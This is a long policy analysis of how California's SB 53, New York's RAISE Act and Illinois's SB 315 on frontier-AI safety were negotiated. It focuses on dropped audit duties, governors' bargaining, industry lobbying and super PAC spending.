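The version of SB 53 that Senator Scott Wiener announced on July 9, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, required published safety protocols and incident reports and protected whistleblowers, including contractors, but did not require audits. He called it "a work in progress". A week later, the Assembly privacy committee proposed yearly audits from 2030, and Wiener agreed. The committee passed the bill 10 to 0. A year earlier, both houses had passed SB 1047 with a stricter audit duty that would have started in 2026. Most legislators were evidently willing to vote for audits.

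One of the committee's arguments for the audit duty was mistaken. Committee staff wrote that New York's legislature had just passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but cited an earlier draft of that bill. When they compared the two bills again in September, they no longer mentioned New York audits.

The proposed duty was mild. The auditor would have sent the attorney general only a high-level summary, which was exempt from public records requests. An auditor who broke the rules would have paid at most $10,000. The duty would have begun about three years after Newsom's final term ends in January 2027.

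In July, SB 53 went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that cost the state money. Twice a year the committee decides in private which bills to release and which to hold indefinitely. SB 53 was one of about 260 bills awaiting a decision, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the committee released it on August 29 with amendments that weakened it. Transformer, in an article with a correction dated September 5, reported that legislators had removed the audit duty the week before. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so both changes were probably made at the Appropriations stage. More amendments followed on September 5.

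Cost is a weak explanation for why the audit duty was dropped. Developers would have hired the auditors, and the state would have handled only their summaries. The committee let through other parts of the bill that cost more. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, includes the committee's estimate that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle incident reports and risk summaries.

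The same analysis lists thirteen recent changes to the bill:

- The audit duty disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Models below the computing threshold no longer counted.
- The attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology would advise the legislature instead.
- Several definitions became narrower.
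- New exemptions covered information already available to the public, losses in share value and lawful federal activity.
- Disclosure rules became simpler, with a lighter version for companies below $500 million in revenue.
- Some safety incidents became reportable only if they caused harm.
- False statements made reasonably and in good faith became exempt.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
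- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Local governments lost the power to regulate frontier models.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. They would send the state confidential summaries instead.

Dropping audits was more serious because the bill also stopped protecting contractors. Committee staff noted in September that outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, would have no protection if they reported a problem. Enforcement would depend largely on the developers' own employees.

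The final bill lowered the maximum fine for the worst repeat offenders but raised it for minor violations. Under the July amendments, the $10 million limit applied only to a repeated violation that was knowing and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit for a first violation of that kind was $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a developer could avoid paying for the first one by correcting it within 30 days. The final bill has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no grace period.

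### Who asked for the cuts?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet. When the Public Press asked who was involved in individual edits and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said on September 17, less than two weeks after the last amendments, that he could not recall many of the details.

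The trade groups' public position gives some clues. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, which the California Legislature analysis quotes, they thanked him for recent improvements and then set out their remaining objections:

- The bill focused on large developers, although small ones could also build dangerous models.
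- It did not make clear that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified.
- It put trade secrets and security information at risk.
- It created special whistleblower rules for one industry.
- It set a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, with no chance to correct the error first.

The trade groups supported their first objection by quoting the governor's working group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, so they probably did not ask for a higher revenue threshold. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations, but the final bill dropped even the 30 days that the July amendments allowed for minor violations. The amendments gave the groups much of what they wanted, but somebody else must have shaped them too.

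On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead sent Newsom a letter asking him to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's report on the letter did not mention any objection to audits. The final bill lets the Office of Emergency Services recognize federal rules that are at least as strict as California's, which is a small part of what OpenAI wanted.

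Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. In its letter, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did. But the letter describes confidential summaries of internal risks, which only the later version of the bill required, and that version no longer contained audits. The endorsement therefore does not show whether Anthropic would have opposed audit requirements.

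The thirteen changes did not end the main trade groups' opposition. KQED still counted the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet among the bill's opponents when Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told Transformer, "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy." If the concessions were needed, it must have been to satisfy the governor, legislators with the power to stop the bill, or large developers that could have campaigned harder against it.

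Wiener told Zeff that some large AI companies did not support SB 53 but were not "at war" with it, as they had been with SB 1047. He was not surprised, because SB 1047 had been more of a liability bill and SB 53 was more of a transparency bill. The July version of SB 53, which included audits, was also a transparency bill. By his explanation, dropping liability had already removed the main cause of the conflict before the audits were removed.

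The evidence about Newsom is indirect. His office took part in the 2025 discussions, whereas Wiener complained that he had not received its input in time in 2024. Wiener also told Zeff that the governor had "laid out a path" and that he had followed it to an agreement. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for helping to refine it. These remarks show that the two sides negotiated, but not that Newsom asked for the audit duty to be removed.

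Wiener came closest to naming the obstacle in February 2026, when he predicted at a Washington conference that audit provisions could eventually return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The remark suggests that he saw Newsom as the obstacle, but it is weak evidence because it is a reporter's paraphrase. California's legislature also returned to the subject sooner than he predicted, with laws on AI auditors in 2026.

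### How strong is the case for each concession?

The case that California had to drop these duties is strongest for liability. Liability was central to the campaign against SB 1047, the governor's experts gave it little support, and the industry's resistance softened once it was removed. Wiener, who wanted it, concluded that it could not pass. A liability duty as broad as the one in SB 1047 probably could not have become law while Newsom was governor.

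The case is weaker for narrower forms of liability. Wiener could have proposed a duty of care that the attorney general could enforce only after a catastrophe, or one with capped damages, but there is no record that he offered Newsom either version. A bill that let injured people sue under the new law might never have reached Newsom. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that such rights are very hard to get through the legislature.

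The shutdown duty is harder to judge, because nobody tried to put it in SB 53. Open-source developers objected to it in 2024, and Wiener changed it in response. The July 2025 amendments only required developers to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled. The final bill omitted even this requirement, though the list of thirteen changes does not include its removal as a separate item.

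Newsom did not object to the shutdown duty in his veto message. The trade groups did not raise it in their September letter either, but by then there was no longer a shutdown duty to oppose. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually turn it off already, so the duty might have been only a small burden on large developers. But neither the governor's experts nor any large company is on record asking for it. Wiener may have given it up unnecessarily, but the evidence does not show that he could have kept it.

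The case that California had to drop these duties is weakest for audits. The veto is little evidence for it, because Newsom rejected a much larger package and did not mention audits in his message. His experts then recommended outside assessment, and a committee passed the audit duty, which would not have begun until 2030, without a dissenting vote. Liability had no comparable support in 2025.

Even so, Wiener may have had to drop the audit duty. The Appropriations Committee could have held the bill indefinitely without giving a public reason. If its leaders had insisted on removing audits, Wiener would have had to agree, even if Newsom had been willing to sign the stronger bill. Newsom's staff could also have objected to audits in private. Either objection would have made the concession necessary, and both fit its timing.

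Critics can reasonably say that nobody has shown that Wiener had to drop the audit duty. To show that he could have kept it, they would need evidence that the Appropriations Committee would have released the bill with audits in it and that Newsom would then have signed it. The experts' report makes Newsom's signature more plausible, but it doesn't cover the committee.

### Could Wiener risk a second veto?

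Supporters can reply that Wiener had to decide before he knew how Newsom would act. Even the weakened bill was not certain to become law. After the audit duty had been dropped, Transformer published a forecast by Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, who was about 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. The risk of a veto was real but smaller than the remaining 25%, which included the chance that Newsom would sign in October.

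Newsom also had political reasons to hesitate. Jim Steyer, who founded the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the governor needed the technology industry's money. In August, Meta launched a political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, both to discourage AI regulation. But Newsom had commissioned the report SB 53 was based on, and polls suggested most of his Democratic constituents did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves.

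A second veto would have left Wiener only one more yearly session before Newsom left office, and Congress might have acted against state laws in the meantime. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump issued an executive order discouraging such regulation.

The more valuable the audits were, the more risk of the bill failing was worth taking to keep them. Suppose SB 53 without audits was worth 0.3, on a scale where a strong law is worth 1, and audits would have raised this to 0.35. With a 75% chance of becoming law, the version without audits was worth 0.225 on average. Keeping the audits would have been worthwhile only if the bill's chance of becoming law had stayed above 0.225 / 0.35, or about 64%. If audits would have raised the bill's value to 0.4, the minimum chance would have been about 56%.

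On these numbers, Wiener could have accepted a drop of 11 to 19 percentage points in the bill's chances of becoming law. Requiring a check, starting in 2030, on whether companies kept their own promises might well have reduced those chances by less than that if Newsom's objections were the only danger. If the Appropriations Committee was ready to hold the bill, the requirement would have reduced them by far more.

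The governor's office took part in the discussions, so Wiener could have asked whether Newsom would veto a bill with an audit duty. If Newsom's staff said he would, Wiener probably had to drop the duty, although they may have been bluffing. If Wiener dropped it without asking, that may still have been prudent, but the risk of a veto is a weaker excuse. In his interviews with Zeff and with Frazier and Rozenshtein, he did not say whether he had asked.

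## Did New York have to accept California's terms?

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December, only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of its text with California's. Unlike Newsom in 2024, she made a written counteroffer and then changed her position, which gives some indication of her limits. Whether she would have accepted audits is unknown, because legislators had already removed that requirement from the bill.

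### What legislators removed before the vote

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores led it in the Assembly. Their first draft, published by the New York State Senate, was close to California's SB 1047. As soon as the law took effect, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with all the main safety duties, including the release ban. The draft also protected whistleblowers and voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

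Legislators amended the bill on June 3 and June 9 and passed it on June 12, according to the bill history in Plural's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*. The version that passed no longer included the audits, the whistleblower section or the clause on contracts. It also had lower fines for the companies that spent most on training. The first draft capped fines at 5% of what a company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for later violations, while the final version capped them at $10 million and $30 million. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

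Bores told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. He gave no similar explanation for dropping audits, although his original memo on the bill had listed outside review of safety plans as one of four things AI companies needed to do. There is also no sign that anyone in Albany tried a milder audit duty, such as the one California's Assembly committee proposed a month later, with a 2030 start date. The sponsors may have had good private reasons to drop audits, but the governor's resistance in December cannot have been one of them.

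The remaining bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Its Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. Legislators of both parties were clearly willing to accept a release ban.

### What Hochul offered and what she agreed to

Hochul controlled when the bill reached her. In New York, the governor asks for a bill when she is ready to consider it, which starts a short period for her to act, as Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The legislature delivered the RAISE Act on December 9, almost six months after passing it. In the meantime, Newsom had signed SB 53, so Hochul could offer legislators an enacted California law that had not existed when they voted.

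The governor sent legislators a marked-up copy of the bill that crossed out the entire text and substituted SB 53's language with minimal changes, according to two people who had reviewed it and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One of them described the message as "Take it or leave it." The deadline was December 20.

The two sides reached a deal on December 19, and Hochul signed the original bill that day. On March 27, 2026, she signed the chapter amendment containing the agreed changes, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The table compares the three positions, using the bill texts, Lapowsky's report and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*.

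| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's offer, December 9 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, generally after harm has occurred | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but generally after harm |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risks | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risks |
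| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | No new office reported | New office with power to write rules, paid for by developers |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on training computing | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Most duties only above $500 million in revenue |

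The sponsors won back something in each of the first four rows and nothing in the last two. The coverage test mattered because a company can train a powerful model before it earns much. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be doing large training runs without revenue. Unlike the original bill, the final law does not cover smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used.

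### How firm was the governor's position?

City & State reported that Hochul initially treated her redline as a best offer, which legislators could not accept. MultiState described a reported threat to veto the bill if they refused. Ten days later she signed an agreement with a deadline one-fifth as long as the one she had proposed, a new regulator and higher fines for repeat violations, so the veto threat, if she made it, was at least partly a bluff.

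Pushing back worked within days in New York, which helps the critics. Supporters of the enacted laws cannot treat a governor's opening position, or an aide's warning of a veto, as proof of what the governor would sign. It also matters more that Wiener has not said whether he asked Newsom to accept audits.

But Hochul gave way on provisions that added little burden for the companies, since large developers would have to publish frameworks and report incidents in California from January 2026 anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times that they supported the final law, according to Andrews. Hochul may also have made a low first offer because she expected to bargain, in which case the final agreement could have been close to her limit.

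The release ban is the clearest example of a provision that a governor refused. Hochul left it out of her offer and kept it out while she conceded other points. In her signing memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." That complaint could apply to the ban, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk. As written, the ban probably could not have become law under Hochul in 2025.

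A narrower ban might have answered Hochul's objection. Legislators could have forbidden a company to release a model that exceeded the risk limits in the company's own framework. The final law forbids such releases only for companies that choose to set limits and promise to respect them. There is no public record that the sponsors offered to make that promise compulsory, or that Hochul refused.

Fines were more negotiable. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million maximum, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but accepted $3 million for repeat violations. Nobody outside the talks knows whether she would have accepted $5 million or $10 million.

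### Could the legislature have refused?

Judging by the vote on the RAISE Act, legislators had enough support to override a veto. An override takes two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. The act had passed with 16 more votes than that in the Senate and 19 more in the Assembly. Democrats had won only 41 Senate seats in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Legislature*, so they would have needed at least one Republican vote. But almost every Republican senator had voted for the bill.

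New York's legislators hardly ever override a governor. Gotham Gazette found no overrides between 1872 and 1976. After Hochul vetoed several major bills, many of which had passed with two-thirds majorities, Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called overrides "nuclear options" in January 2024 (City & State, 2024). Legislators need the governor's cooperation on the budget and hundreds of other bills, and many who voted for the RAISE Act would not have fought her over it.

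Timing also weakened the legislators' position. The legislature was not due back until January 7, 2026. Had Hochul let the year end without signing the bill, a pocket veto would have killed it, and legislators would have had to pass it again.

A veto was possible but not especially likely. Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that legislators passed in 2025, or about 16%, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). That was more than usual, but Transformer reported in October that insiders thought she was unlikely to veto the RAISE Act outright, particularly after SB 53 had become law. It also reported that 84% of New Yorkers polled supported the bill.

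A veto would also have harmed the public less than usual, because SB 53 was due to bind the large developers from January 1, 2026, and they do not write a separate safety framework for each state. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing the redline, which would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish the same violations. The sponsors therefore had little to lose by rejecting Hochul's first offer. They had more to lose by rejecting the final one, which included faster reporting than California required and a regulator that California did not have.

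Avoiding delay was not much of a reason to accept California's terms either. The original act would have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, but the final law starts on January 1, 2027. Legislators could have let the bill die, passed a new one in the spring of 2026 and kept the same starting date. Waiting carried some risk, because they would still have had to persuade the same governor and President Trump had issued his executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025.

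Legislators could also have kept the release ban by breaking their agreement with Hochul and not passing the chapter amendment, though no one appears to have suggested it. The original bill became law when she signed it and would have stayed law without the amendment. By its own terms it took effect around March 19, 2026, so the ban was apparently in force for about a week before she signed the amendment. Breaking the agreement would have given New York the strongest frontier AI law in the country. But it would also have given Hochul good reason never to sign another bill in exchange for a promise to amend it, and legislators rely on such promises every year.

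### Did California's law become a ceiling?

The critics' second premise is that other governments copy a weak law and it becomes the standard. The redline is direct evidence for this, because Hochul used SB 53's exact words to replace a stronger bill that the legislature had already passed. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling."

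Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, urged Hochul and the sponsors to use the framework that was "already more or less agreed to" in California, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). According to the article, matching laws in the two states would in effect create a national standard and make stronger measures harder to enact. Hochul apparently followed SB 53 more closely than even Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, though Tech:NYC declined to comment.

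The bargaining model explains why an existing law elsewhere can have this effect. With no protection in place, a governor whose ideal is 0.3 would sign anything up to 0.6. If California's law already gives New Yorkers protection worth 0.25, she is only 0.05 from her ideal without signing anything, so she will accept nothing above 0.35. Legislators then lose less if she vetoes the bill, but they can also gain much less by bargaining. The model therefore predicts a law slightly stronger than California's, which is what New York got.

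But SB 53 may also have saved the New York bill. Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had called on Hochul to veto it. Without SB 53, the most prominent decision by a governor on frontier AI would have been Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and Hochul would have had no tested compromise to offer. She might have signed a stronger law, or none. The insiders who thought SB 53 made a veto less likely identified a real benefit, so the redline alone does not show that California's law left New York worse off.

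The redline does show how much the exact content of SB 53 mattered. If Wiener had kept the audit duty in August, Hochul's near-verbatim copy might well have included it. She could have struck it out, or chosen a different model because of it, but she would have had to decide to do so. Dropping audits in California may also have kept an audit duty out of New York's law, and any judgment of whether the concession was worth making should account for that possibility.

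Bores told City & State that the sponsors had proved SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety but "merely a first step." Gounardes called New York's law the strongest in the country. Both were defending a compromise they had made, and Bores was running for Congress, but the law's text partly supports them. It goes further than California's law, and *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), from Gounardes's office, lists the new regulator, the reporting deadline, the more detailed safety plans and the higher fines.

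All of these make a disclosure law stricter, but none is the kind of binding provision that legislators gave up in either state. New York went further than SB 53 on disclosure but not on release decisions.

The new office may eventually change that, though probably not by itself. The amended text from the New York State Senate lets the office add reporting and publication requirements, but that power would be a weak basis for ordering audits or blocking a release. From January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law.

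### Did money and threats change the outcome?

Much of the industry's campaign was public. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York in 2025, Transformer found. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Google showed the network's ads against the RAISE Act more than 6 million times. The AI Alliance, whose members include universities as well as companies, spent another $17,000 to $25,000 on advertising, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). The bill's sponsors claimed that opponents had spent "millions" but did not publish a breakdown.

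Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman had backed in August 2025, started with a much larger sum, more than $100 million, to spend on elections. A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It made Bores its first major target and released its first attack ad against him in the same week that Hochul sent her redline, more than six months before the primary. Bores told Rolling Stone, as quoted by Fox News, that his reaction was, "Oh, this is a message to the governor." One of Lapowsky's sources also guessed that the super PAC had scared Hochul.

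Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores held one that raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed the bill to collect from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions."

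The timing of the ad and the redline suggests that money may have influenced Hochul, but she had other reasons to choose California's text. It was about to take effect for the same companies, it gave her a law to sign, and it let her present New York and California as setting a common standard while Congress did nothing. If fear of a super PAC did change her mind, the concessions would still have been necessary to get her signature. But she might then accept stronger terms if she came to fear it less.

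Bores's primary was the first good test of that threat. On June 23, 2026, he lost the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 39.1% to 35%. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, and that groups linked to Anthropic spent more than twice as much, $19.26 million, to support him.

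Lasher, who won, was not an ally of the super PAC. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after his victory he promised to pursue an AI agenda similar to Bores's. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he had been the favorite and that former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. With so much other money in the race, nobody can say how many votes Bores lost because of the attacks.

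Leading the Future's involvement may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports stronger AI laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after campaigning against AI super PAC money.

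Still, a super PAC can frighten legislators without changing who wins. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group had opposed the RAISE Act, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that they will become targets if they push AI regulation without the industry's input. But Bores had sent the leading AI companies a draft about a year before Hochul's decision, and some had given detailed comments. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next bill would see that Bores consulted the industry, became a target anyway and lost.

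That legislator would also see that supporting the RAISE Act did Lasher no visible harm. The danger seems to fall mainly on a bill's sponsor rather than on colleagues who vote for it, so it is a poor explanation for weak laws where a willing sponsor already exists, as in New York in 2025. It could do more to deter legislators from introducing strong bills, especially if the next sponsor cannot count on $19 million from the other side. Kovacevich thought another contest like this one was unlikely.

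## Does the Illinois audit law show that more was possible?

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026 (Carson, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. New York's sponsors had dropped the audit requirement before their vote, and California's SB 53 had lost it in August 2025. The Illinois bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and it became law about nine months after Newsom signed SB 53.

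Illinois is the closest thing to a test of whether California could have kept audits, because the two laws are otherwise very similar. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a template shared by California, New York and Illinois, with the audit as Illinois's most notable addition. But Illinois acted in a different year, under a different governor, and with the support of two of the largest AI companies.

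### How the audit works

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

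The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and make no materially false statements about any of this. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections.

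The Illinois act does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether the framework is strict enough. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", which is broader than the act's wording. The law firm Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it.

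If a framework promises that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the contracts and the test results. Other promises give an auditor nothing to check, such as one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to promise less, and the act does not set a minimum for what a framework must promise.

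The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of its internal controls.

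Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may make the same redactions. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked for the full report.

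Auditors also have little freedom to warn the public. The developer can bind them to confidentiality, and the act's whistleblower protections cover only the developer's employees.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical audit is not itself a violation, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum fines, and the audit would give the attorney general evidence of the violation. California's attorney general can punish the same conduct but has to learn of it some other way.

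Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The act creates no private right of action, so people cannot sue a developer for breaking it. Like the laws in California and New York, it preserves existing rights and remedies. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* describes the change as clarifying that "no civil liability is created", which is too broad because the act imposes civil penalties.

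Illinois's audit is weaker than the one in SB 1047, which would also have checked whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It is stronger than the audit California dropped from SB 53. That audit would have started in 2030 and given the attorney general only a confidential high-level summary. Illinois therefore enacted more than California's Assembly committee asked for.

### How the bill passed

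SB 315 dated from January 2025, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, an amendment replaced its whole text in May 2026. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the new text on May 11, and the House gave final approval sixteen days later, on May 27. In California, by comparison, opponents had about six weeks to work against the audit duty before it was removed.

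The audit was the most disputed part of the bill in committee. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said the first draft would have let his next-door neighbor serve as an auditor. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had lobbied against the RAISE Act, told CNHI that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers.

Kudon's objection does not apply well to the bill, because the audit duty covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He replied that $500 million will not be much money as the industry grows. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above the computing threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even so, a company that meets both the revenue and computing thresholds can afford an auditor.

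Edly-Allen filed a revised text on May 19. The table compares her first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the law that Pritzker signed.

| | First draft, May 11 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Who can audit | Any third party that follows best practices | A competent third party with no financial ties to the developer |
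| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance found | Material deviations, and whether the developer "substantially complied" |
| What officials can see on request | The report, redacted only where federal law requires | The report with the developer's usual redactions |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | The whole act, but only if the federal rules require equivalent audits |
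| Private lawsuits | Not mentioned | No new right to sue |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

CNHI reports that the changes followed requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill. It does not say who asked for which change. The later start and the wider redactions helped developers. The rules on independence addressed Curran's complaint and made the audit more credible.

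The change to the federal clause also protects the audit. If the federal government adopts its own rules, developers can follow those instead of Illinois's law, but only if the federal rules require audits that are at least roughly as strict.

Industry did not get everything it might have wanted. Under the Illinois General Assembly's May 19 text, a company was not the developer of a version of its model that an unaffiliated person had modified, but that clause is missing from the signed law. California's trade groups had asked Wiener for something similar.

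Illinois negotiators kept the audit and changed its terms, whereas California dropped the duty without any public attempt to amend it first. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said the audit stayed because House legal staff and a group of legislators had checked whether any firms could do the work, and found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could. "We were comfortable keeping it in the bill," he said in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

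In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project named the four largest accounting firms and smaller research groups such as METR and Transluce among the possible auditors. But the law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act demands.

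The main trade groups continued to oppose the bill, but no House member voted against it. A TechNet representative objected in committee on May 20, a day after the revised text appeared, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. On the morning of the House vote, the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google and Andreessen Horowitz, asked legislators to reject the bill. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also opposed it.

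These groups had fought the earlier bills too. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights credits Illinois with holding firm where New York gave in. It says New York passed an audit requirement and lost it in later negotiations, but the bill's sponsors had removed the audit before either house voted. The comparison still favors Illinois, but it shows a difference between the two states' legislatures rather than between their governors, Pritzker and Hochul.

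### How OpenAI and Anthropic came to support an audit law

In Illinois, two leading developers publicly supported a bill that included audits, an advantage that the sponsors in California and New York lacked when they dropped audits from their bills.

OpenAI's position had changed the most. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules through European or federal commitments. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds pointed out that the latest amendments to SB 53 had already made several of OpenAI's complaints about the burden obsolete. By December OpenAI supported New York's final law.

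In May 2026 Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's policy work now centered on getting a series of similar state laws passed. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* explains that the company would prefer a national framework, but until there is one, states can create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. Crowell & Moring note that on the day of the House vote, OpenAI also published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements.

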